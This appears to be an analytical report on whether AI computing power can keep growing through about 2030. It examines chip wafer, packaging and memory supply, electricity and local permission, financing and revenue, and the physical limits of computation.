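The processor in an AI chip is made on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of the same circuit. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's wafers in the 3 nm and 5 nm classes, which current AI chips use. Epoch AI estimated the number of these wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million for the chips of 2025, by dividing TSMC's revenue from these classes by the price of a wafer. Epoch AI's earlier study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* put TSMC's own capacity at 2.2 million a year in early 2024. Output therefore seems to have risen by about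 a third in a year, although the two estimates use different methods.

TSMC's factories ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), so they can produce little more. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told Focus Taiwan that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC raised its investment budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and announced 13 factories for wafers and packaging in Taiwan. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that the company had nearly 25 projects under way worldwide by October. One is an extra 3 nm factory that should start production in the first half of 2028. Even so, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand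 was widening or narrowing, because customers kept raising their orders.

Most advanced wafers still go into phones, PCs and other products. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025. AI companies can therefore also grow by outbidding other buyers for wafers that TSMC already makes. One company has bought most of the output of an advanced process before, when Apple took about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2023.

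Outbidding other buyers for wafers is much faster than building factories, but AI's share can't exceed 100%. The leading developers' growing share of AI chips has the same limit. From a share of 12%, outbidding can multiply AI's supply of wafers by at most 8.3 (1/0.12). If AI's use of wafers doubles every year while total output grows by 20% to 30%, AI's share reaches 100% in four to five years, or around 2030. After that, its supply can grow only as fast as the industry's output, at 20% to 30% a year.

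The slowdown would probably start earlier, as the remaining phone and PC makers bid harder for their wafers. The 12% also leaves out some of AI's demand, because programming agents need many ordinary processors as well as AI chips. TSMC makes almost all of these on the same kinds of wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) predicts that logic will become a more serious bottleneck as chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to 3 nm.

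### Packaging and memory

TSMC joins an AI chip's processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon that contains thousands of short connections. It calls this packaging process CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. In 2025, the four designers used over 90% of both the world's CoWoS capacity and its HBM. Epoch AI concludes from this that packaging and memory, not logic, limited the output of AI chips that year.

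AI's high share of HBM purchases is not enough to show this, because hardly anybody else buys HBM. The share would be close to 90% even if the factories were half idle. The history of the shortages is better evidence. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC's expansion eased the shortage. Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, and by spring 2026 all three makers had effectively sold out.

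Packaging has since become scarce again. In July 2026, Wei told investors that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth and that he welcomed competing technologies that could take over some of the work. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging and both of TSMC's newest classes of wafer were still in short supply.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the table combines the benchmarks Epoch AI uses up to 2025 with later estimates and plans. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives the figures for 2026 and 2028. The 2027 figure is market talk, reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). Each year's average is the midpoint between capacity at the end of the previous year and capacity at the end of that year.

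| Year | CoWoS wafers a month at year end | Average over the year | Growth in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | – | – |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 26,000 | – |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 54,000 | 2.1-fold |
| 2026 (estimate) | 130,000 | 100,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 (reported plan) | 200,000 | 165,000 | 1.7-fold |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 | 230,000 | 1.4-fold |

In 2025, the computing power of AI chips sold grew 2.7-fold while average packaging capacity grew 2.1-fold, so each packaging wafer carried about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. If that gain continues each year, planned packaging capacity allows computing power to grow about 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.8-fold in 2028, which would be a clear slowdown in growth two years in a row.

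But TSMC has exceeded such plans before. In 2024 it was on course to process about 34,000 wafers a month by the end of the year and planned to increase that by 60% a year through 2026, which would have brought it to 87,000. It is now on course for about 130,000, and the bank Mizuho has raised its estimate for 2026 from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). TSMC can still raise its plans for 2028, because packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, much less time than it takes to build a wafer factory.

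Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Micron put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, though part of that growth may come from higher prices. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Their total component spending rose from $22 billion to $52 billion a year, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Newer chips contain more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200.

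The cost shares are uncertain. Setting memory's cost at one end of its range and all other costs at the opposite end gives memory a share of between 42% and 62% at the start and between 54% and 73% at the end. The rise is more certain than either level, because an error in the assumed price of memory would probably shift both shares in the same direction.

More than 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already goes to AI, so taking the rest would increase AI's supply by only a tenth. But HBM is a small part of the memory industry, and its makers can convert production lines from ordinary memory to HBM. Much of the growth in HBM production in 2024 came from such conversions. These conversions leave less memory for other buyers, and TSMC reports that rising component prices are hurting sales of cheaper consumer devices.

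Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the machines that print the circuits. Memory makers also have a strong incentive to expand. One had a gross margin of 86%, compared with 67.7% at TSMC.

### Electricity

One gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as the state of New York. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing power at the largest site has grown even faster because newer chips use less energy per operation.

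The American grid is growing far more slowly than the power supplied to data centres. Since 2000, that supply has grown by an average of 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden reported in *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026). The problem is less immediate than these percentages suggest, because data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. At that share, growth of 19% adds demand equal to about 1% of grid capacity a year, while the grid grows by 2%. If both rates continued, data centres would need all of the grid's growth once their share reached 10.5% (2/19), which would take about five years.

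Howden also calculated that if data centres' share of the grid stayed at 5%, they would need up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 gigawatts, from other sources by 2030. Howden considers this unlikely. Simple arithmetic gives a similar percentage. If demand grows 2.4-fold in five years and the grid grows 1.1-fold, 54% of the power must come from elsewhere.

National totals don't show the delays at particular sites. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that companies could build gas and solar plants in under two years, but that new plants waited about five years on average to connect to the grid. Transformers took up to two years to arrive, and transmission lines took about ten years to complete. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant whom Arshad quotes, says utilities "got out of practice" during 25 years when demand hardly grew.

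Developers therefore increasingly build their own power plants, usually gas-fired, next to the data centre. Some states now require them to supply their own power. Cost is not the main obstacle, since in Epoch AI's 2024 figures a gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100 chips that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. The United States has also built gas plants quickly before, adding 25 gigawatts a year between 2000 and 2010.

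But gas turbines are now scarce, and a gas plant needs a pipeline. In New Mexico, regulators blocked the pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026). Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, a legal step to protect itself financially if the project is late or fails.

Developers can also buy power directly from existing plants. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania, but two utilities objected that the data centre would avoid paying its fair share of the grid's costs. Developers could also divide one training run among sites in different regions. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a developer could get 2 to 45 gigawatts this way by 2030, compared with 1 to 5 gigawatts at a single site.

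### Construction and local permission

Epoch AI (2025) found that a company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. It follows each project through satellite images, permits and company announcements, and gives each milestone the earliest date by which it expects the site to have reached it. The figures cover the leading projects of some of the world's richest companies, so they show what is possible, not what is typical.

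Ordinary projects are likely to take longer. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to overrun the one to two years developers plan for. The Week cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be completed in the near term. It also reports that workers are in short supply and that first-time developers are building almost half of the planned American capacity.

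If half of all planned capacity failed to materialize every year, actual capacity would run one doubling, or about nine months, behind schedule but grow just as fast. Growth would slow only if the share of failures kept rising.

Local opposition could make it rise. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that in July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on building new large data centres, which lasts one year, and that 127 other American jurisdictions have similar ones. In the first quarter of 2026, opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In one survey, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, up from 42% a year earlier. Arshad cites another survey that found 61% opposed.

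On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures about data centres, and data centres lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*; Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned all data centres. Data centres' one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI among voters' concerns.

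These votes have little direct effect, because most of the communities are small, some of the measures were only advisory, and a developer can often build in the next county. The pressure on state governments could matter more. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that support a pause, and they expect the opposition to slow construction.

Much of the opposition is about money, which developers can do something about. In a study Arshad describes, Cornell University researchers estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025. Across four grids, data centres paid 38% of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused. New York plans to use its moratorium to decide how to make data centres pay more for electricity or supply their own. If other states do the same, higher costs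 for developers could replace some of the bans, and building would resume. Objections to noise, water use and the loss of land would remain.

### Export controls

American export controls affect who gets AI chips more than how many are made. As long as chips are scarce, other buyers will take those that Chinese companies cannot have. In December 2024, for example, Samsung shipped China an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), worth about $1.4 billion. New American rules then ended most of this trade, and by the second half of 2025 the four American designers were using nearly all of the world's HBM.

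The shortage has also affected export rules. To sell Nvidia's H200 to China, an exporter has to show that this will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects to need a year or more between major models, twice as long as now, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model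 development* (2026).

### Epoch AI's forecast of 2024

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each of several limits would allow, and concluded that a run of that size would probably be possible. It expected power to become the limiting factor first, then chip production.

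| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Looser |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | More power in use than expected, but more local opposition |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Looser |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Unclear |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Still far off |

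Chip production has changed the most. Epoch AI calculated that the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Total sales since 2022 should pass that number during 2027, even if growth slows to a doubling that year. Epoch AI had expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and packaging capacity has since grown at about the top of that range, roughly doubling each year. The memory shortage has not eased in the same way. In 2024, memory makers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026, and the shortage is now expected to last beyond 2027.

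Power use has also grown faster than expected. Epoch AI's central projection was that power use by AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 gigawatts in 2030, which implies about 8 gigawatts by mid-2026. If AI worldwide now draws at least 20 gigawatts, and the United States' share of that power matches its 72% share of AI computing power, the country already uses at least 14 gigawatts for AI.

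Single sites have grown too. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said it would be hard to find a place for a 5-gigawatt data centre, and Korolov now reports plans for one in Louisiana. Even 5 gigawatts may not be enough for the largest systems. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes a later Epoch AI projection, from April 2025, that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial facility uses.

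Local permission has become harder to get. Epoch AI's 2024 discussion of politics dealt mainly with power plants, pipelines and transmission lines, while the 2026 moratoriums stop the data centres themselves.

Epoch AI considered a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030. Hyperion, the largest site planned for early 2028, would provide about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than a third of that, if the whole site ran for nine months at 8-bit precision. A developer would need a site more than three times as large, or several sites working together, to reach the projected total in the same time.

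### Do shortages delay growth or cap it?

The record so far suggests that shortages delay growth rather than stop it. Packaging, memory and logic wafers have all been scarce since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, yet the computing power of the chips sold each year has kept growing by a factor of at least 2.5. Shortages raise prices and profits, which pay for new factories. Companies have also got around some bottlenecks, for example by converting memory production lines or generating power on site.

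However, a series of delays can permanently lower the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold, because they want to see whether each step pays off before committing to the next. The early steps only required renting some chips. Later ones required buying tens of thousands of chips, and the next will require new data centres and chip factories. If a tenfold step takes *T* years, computing power grows by a factor of 10^(1/*T*) a year. It grows tenfold a year if a step takes one year, 3.2-fold if it takes two and 1.8-fold if it takes four, which is about as long as it takes to build a new chip factory.

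Companies can avoid part of this slowdown by starting to build before the previous step has proved worthwhile, as TSMC is doing with its factories for 2028, but then they have to rely on forecasts. Wei told investors that he believes what each customer says about future demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks its customers' progress on their data centres, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

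None of these shortages is likely to stop growth before 2029. The packaging plans suggest roughly twofold growth a year until then, and somewhat more if TSMC exceeds them again. The larger slowdown could come around 2030, when AI would be using nearly all advanced wafers and American data centres would need all of the grid's growth. Even then, if wafer output grew by 20% to 30% a year and each wafer still carried 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, AI's computing power would grow 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year. Faster growth in 2030 would require many more chip factories, and companies would have to start building most of them by 2027. A transmission line started now would probably not be ready until the mid-2030s.

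## Can the spending keep growing?

The computing power that companies buy equals the money they spend multiplied by the computing power that each dollar buys. The yearly growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold, spending has to grow 1.68-fold a year, or nearly eightfold over four years. Spending will very probably rise again in 2027, but sustaining this rate until 2030 would take about 6% of world output.

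### What eightfold growth would cost

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026 was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua. Data centres supplied about 93% of it, a rate of roughly $430 billion a year, and eight times that would be $3.4 trillion a year.

Chips are only part of the spending, because they also need buildings, cooling and power equipment. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world product. The table starts from that figure and assumes that world product grows 5% a year in current dollars.

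| Year | AI investment | Share of world product | New computing power (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.9% | 1 |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 1.4% | 2.5 |
| 2028 | $2.8 trillion | 2.3% | 6 |
| 2029 | $4.7 trillion | 3.7% | 16 |
| 2030 | $7.9 trillion | 5.9% | 39 |

Over four years, spending would have to grow elevenfold if price-performance improves 1.36-fold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, but only fivefold if it improves 1.66-fold a year, the high end.

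The two factors also affect each other. When chips are scarce, some of the extra spending raises prices instead of buying more chips, and this may have happened in 2026. Nvidia's revenue doubled while the computing power sold worldwide grew about 2.5-fold, so a dollar bought only about 1.25 times as much computing power as a year earlier. The comparison is rough because Nvidia is not the whole market. A lull in chip improvement before the Rubin generation would also produce much the same figures.

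Nvidia kept $65.3 billion of its quarterly revenue as profit. If competition halved that profit, the same chips would cost 28% less and each dollar would buy 1.4 times as much. This one-time gain would replace about eight months of growth in spending.

If chips keep improving at the usual rate, spending would have to fall by about a third in a year before the total computing power of the chips sold declined.

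### Investment overtakes cash flow

The hyperscalers have paid for most of the expansion so far. Their investment quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues estimate that it is on track to reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Financial analysts were slow to expect this growth. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

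Until recently, these companies could pay for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash that a business brings in before it invests. Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle from spring 2023 to early 2026. Operating cash flow was growing 23% a year and investment 70%. If those trends continued, investment would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving the companies with no free cash flow, the cash that remains after investment.

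Investment overtook operating cash flow at about the projected time. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Investment had never exceeded operating cash flow in earlier data, which go back to 2011. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter, within the range Epoch AI gave for different starting dates. Ehsan's figures imply that investment doubled in a year while operating cash flow grew by nearly 30%, so both grew faster than the fitted curves.

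The forecasts for individual companies were less accurate. The investment plans in the table come from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | Planned investment in 2026 | Crossing projected by Epoch AI | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Mid-2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
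| Microsoft | $170 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Meta's free cash flow turned negative a year earlier than expected. A European fine and a stock of TPUs for sale made Alphabet's free cash flow look worse in the third quarter, but it was already negative in the second.

These companies can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because they pay for a server at once but spread the cost over several years in their profit accounts (six years at Alphabet). Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But further growth now depends on outside money or savings. FactSet (2026) describes a shift towards bonds, new shares and large leases. Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from shares in the third quarter, and in October Microsoft sold $25 billion of dollar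 bonds, its first since 2017.

The five companies also cut their purchases of their own shares from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. That freed $68 billion, but ending the purchases entirely would free only another $13.6 billion.

If investment and operating cash flow both come to about $730 billion in 2026 and then grow at Epoch AI's fitted rates, the five companies would need about $340 billion of outside money in 2027, $1 trillion in 2028 and $2.2 trillion in 2029. Lenders might well provide the $340 billion, because these are some of the world's most profitable companies. Covering the $2.2 trillion would require either much faster growth in cash flow or a large share of the world's savings.

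### Lending against future revenue

AI developers need even more outside money relative to their size. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic now spends over twenty times as much on computing in one quarter as the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. OpenAI forecasts that its data centres will draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, the extra capacity would cost about $380 billion to build, more than nine times OpenAI's annualised revenue in August 2026. OpenAI rents its capacity, so other companies have to raise most of that money.

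Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic does it. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI has traced nearly that much debt. The largest deal works as follows:

- Investors agree to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the purpose.
- That company buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
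- Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If they stop, the lenders have a claim on the hardware.
- Broadcom, which sells the systems, covers most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt.

The lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Another $15.2 billion of loans is paying for five data centres, and Google is covering part of the risk that the tenant stops paying rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' growth.

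The deals are good evidence for 2026 and 2027 but weaker for later years. Broadcom and Google profit from the sales they guarantee, so a fall in demand for AI would reduce their income just as the guarantees came due. The partners also want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the hardware alone would cost up to $700 billion, and guarantees on that scale would be a burden even for Google.

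Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, already pay much more to borrow. CoreWeave, one of the largest, had third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). It spent $846 million, or 23% of that revenue, on interest. CoreWeave now relies partly on its customers, who paid $2.1 billion in advance. Such payments move the financing problem to the customers, who need cash of their own to solve it.

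### Will revenue pay for it?

The best argument that the spending can continue is how fast AI revenue has grown. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold, from $30 billion to $105 billion, in the first eight months of 2026. Hardly any company with more than $1 billion in revenue has ever doubled it in a year.

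Judging by Anthropic's figures, customers seem able to cover much of the computing bill. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter, and its annualised revenue had reached a reported $65 billion by the end of July. That revenue figure would be somewhat lower under OpenAI's accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy its models through a cloud company, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share.

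You and Bye give three reasons to expect slower growth. The two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again. Programming agents became good enough for widespread use in late 2025, and the resulting surge may fade as ChatGPT's did after 2023. Revenue that tripled every year would equal the world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow before then.

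How much it slows makes a large difference. Generative AI as a whole earns close to $200 billion a year, about a fifth of AI investment. If revenue tripled each year while investment grew 1.68-fold, revenue would catch up in less than three years. If it only doubled, catching up would take nine. (Some of the investment serves advertising and other businesses whose income does not count as AI revenue, so the actual gap is smaller.)

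The research company Gartner (2026) doubts that revenue will cover the spending. It expects about $7 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030, and at most $3.6 trillion of revenue for the data centres from 2025 to 2030. The owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue to cover their investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner warns that they may have to write off more than $3.5 trillion. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) explains that Gartner credits no more than 30% of AI revenue to the infrastructure. The rest goes to companies that sell models, applications and services.

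The 30% may be too low for model developers, since Anthropic's computing costs are about 60% of its revenue. But Gartner's total also includes software companies that spend much less of their revenue on computing.

The cut-off in 2030 matters more. Suppose investment follows Gartner's forecast, and each dollar brings in 25 cents a year for six years, starting the year after it is spent. That is a return of about 13% a year before running costs. Yet revenue by the end of 2030 would be about $3.6 trillion, the same as Gartner's figure, because most of the data centres would still have years of income ahead. A shortfall in 2030 is therefore compatible with a decent return. The shortfall would become a loss if the hardware earned much less as it aged, which is plausible because old chips compete with better new ones. Gartner does not expect a 12% return before the end of 2032.

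Growth in computing power would slow even with the investment Gartner considers excessive. Gartner expects annual investment to approach $2 trillion by 2030, growing about 1.2-fold a year. If price-performance keeps improving at its usual rate, new computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

### The fall in share prices

Investors became more doubtful in October 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology shares, reached a record on 6 October and then began to fall. CoreWeave's shares fell 17% in the week after Gartner published its estimate, and Meta's fell 7% in a day after it reported negative free cash flow. By the end of the month, the large companies that make up the Nasdaq 100 had lost $1 trillion in value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the loss to fears about AI spending.

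The steepest fall came on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won control of Congress. According to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% that day and ended nearly 12% below its record. Nvidia fell 9% and its competitor AMD 17%. Gioino (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that American shares as a whole lost roughly $3 trillion.

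Many analysts blamed the election, because newly elected Democrats might restrict data centres. The pattern of losses on 4 November supports this explanation. The power company Vistra fell 14% and the equipment maker Vertiv 13%, while some of the large technology companies that pay for data centres rose. MacCarthy and Klaus argue instead that investors had recognised the industry was building too much, and they point to the losses before the election. The index was already almost 7% below its record before 5 November, so the election can explain at most about half of the fall. Interest rates had also risen in late summer, which hurt companies that depend on loans.

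Both explanations could be true. Voters' opposition limits where companies can build, but some of the chips could go to other states or countries. Doubts about revenue would reduce the number of chips that companies order.

### Orders already placed

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years and how much they will pay for those earnings, so it can fall by a tenth in a month without the company cancelling any chip orders. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. 中财网's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流 但AI订单2.5万亿锁定长期增长* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance portal, puts undelivered customer orders at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle at $2.5 trillion, up $160 billion in a quarter. Most of the computing power due in 2027 therefore comes from decisions that companies made before share prices fell.

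Orders are less certain than deliveries. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the cloud companies' large customers, so some of the $2.5 trillion depends on money that these two have yet to earn or raise. Customers can also renegotiate or delay their orders.

Lower share prices affect new projects mainly by making it more expensive to raise money. A company that issues shares after a fall has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, lowered the valuation it was seeking from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. On 5 November, the annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record 12.7% of the debt's value. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are therefore likely to cut back before Amazon or Microsoft does.

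The effect should be largest from 2028. The bank UBS estimated that about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States that year was at risk from construction pauses. If the country kept its 72% share of AI computing power, losing all the at-risk capacity would reduce the world's additions by about 22%. Growth that year would fall from 2.5-fold to roughly twofold, unless the chips were installed elsewhere.

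Companies have given only limited information about their plans since the fall. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, three smaller data-centre companies. Nvidia's record revenue, announced on 17 November, came mostly from orders placed before the fall. In late October, Amazon had said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet had said it expected a significant increase.

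The budgets that the hyperscalers announce in early 2027 will be a better test. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would have to plan to spend about $1.2 trillion that year to keep growing their spending 1.68-fold annually. Fitzgerald considers $1 trillion likely, which would be about 1.4 times the 2026 total. With normal gains in price-performance, that would buy about twice as much new computing power as in 2026, close to what the plans for chip packaging allow.

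## How far away are the limits set by physics?

The absolute limits on computing power are decades away, but the speed of light already restricts how quickly distant chips can exchange data. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, they would probably reach the energy-efficiency limit of present transistor technology around 2038. Before then, if growth continued at today's pace, AI would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates.

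### The absolute limits

| Limit | What it restricts | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Energy needed to erase one bit | *kT* ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 27 °C |
| Speed of light | Delay over a distance *d* | *d*/*c* | 3.3 nanoseconds per metre |
| Bremermann | Bits that a mass *m* can process per second | *mc*²/*h* | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram |
| Bekenstein | Bits in a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* | 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) | 1.6 × 10⁴² for one kilogram in one litre |

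(*k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *c* the speed of light, *h* Planck's constant and *ħ* the same constant divided by 2π. A joule is one watt for one second.)

Landauer's limit is the least heat that must be released when a bit is erased, which turns two possible states into one. Bremermann's limit comes from quantum mechanics, in which a system needs a minimum time to change into a state distinguishable from its current one. The more energy the system has, the shorter that minimum time is.

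The Bremermann and Bekenstein limits have no practical importance. Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* cites a similar calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. All its mass would have to become energy, so it would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can perform about 2 × 10²² operations a second. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's AI chips would pass Lloyd's limit for one kilogram in about 70 years, so even this limit would not allow a century of such growth.

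Ordinary matter has a lower speed limit because, above about 10¹⁵ changes of state per second, the energy involved breaks chemical bonds. Sandberg estimates that current computers switch about five orders of magnitude more slowly than that.

The speed of light already constrains AI hardware. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, so parts that must respond to each other within a cycle have to be close together. Packing them closer concentrates the heat. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects that by 2027 a server rack the size of a refrigerator will draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Bandwidth also has a physical limit, and Sandberg calculates that growth of 50% a year would reach it before 2100.

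### Energy per operation

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that an H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Each operation takes about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), which is roughly 240 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit.

That ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because one operation erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors, and that a 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as many. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum energy for a 16-bit operation is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the H100 uses 500,000 times as much.

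The H100 dates from 2022, but it is still a fair yardstick for the chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, with 12 gigawatts for the chips themselves and the rest for cooling, networking and other equipment. The chips' 12 gigawatts works out to 600 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for an actual H100.

Much of the energy goes into moving data. Ho and colleagues give these typical costs:

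| Step | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | About 0.15 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Moving one bit off the chip | 1–10 |
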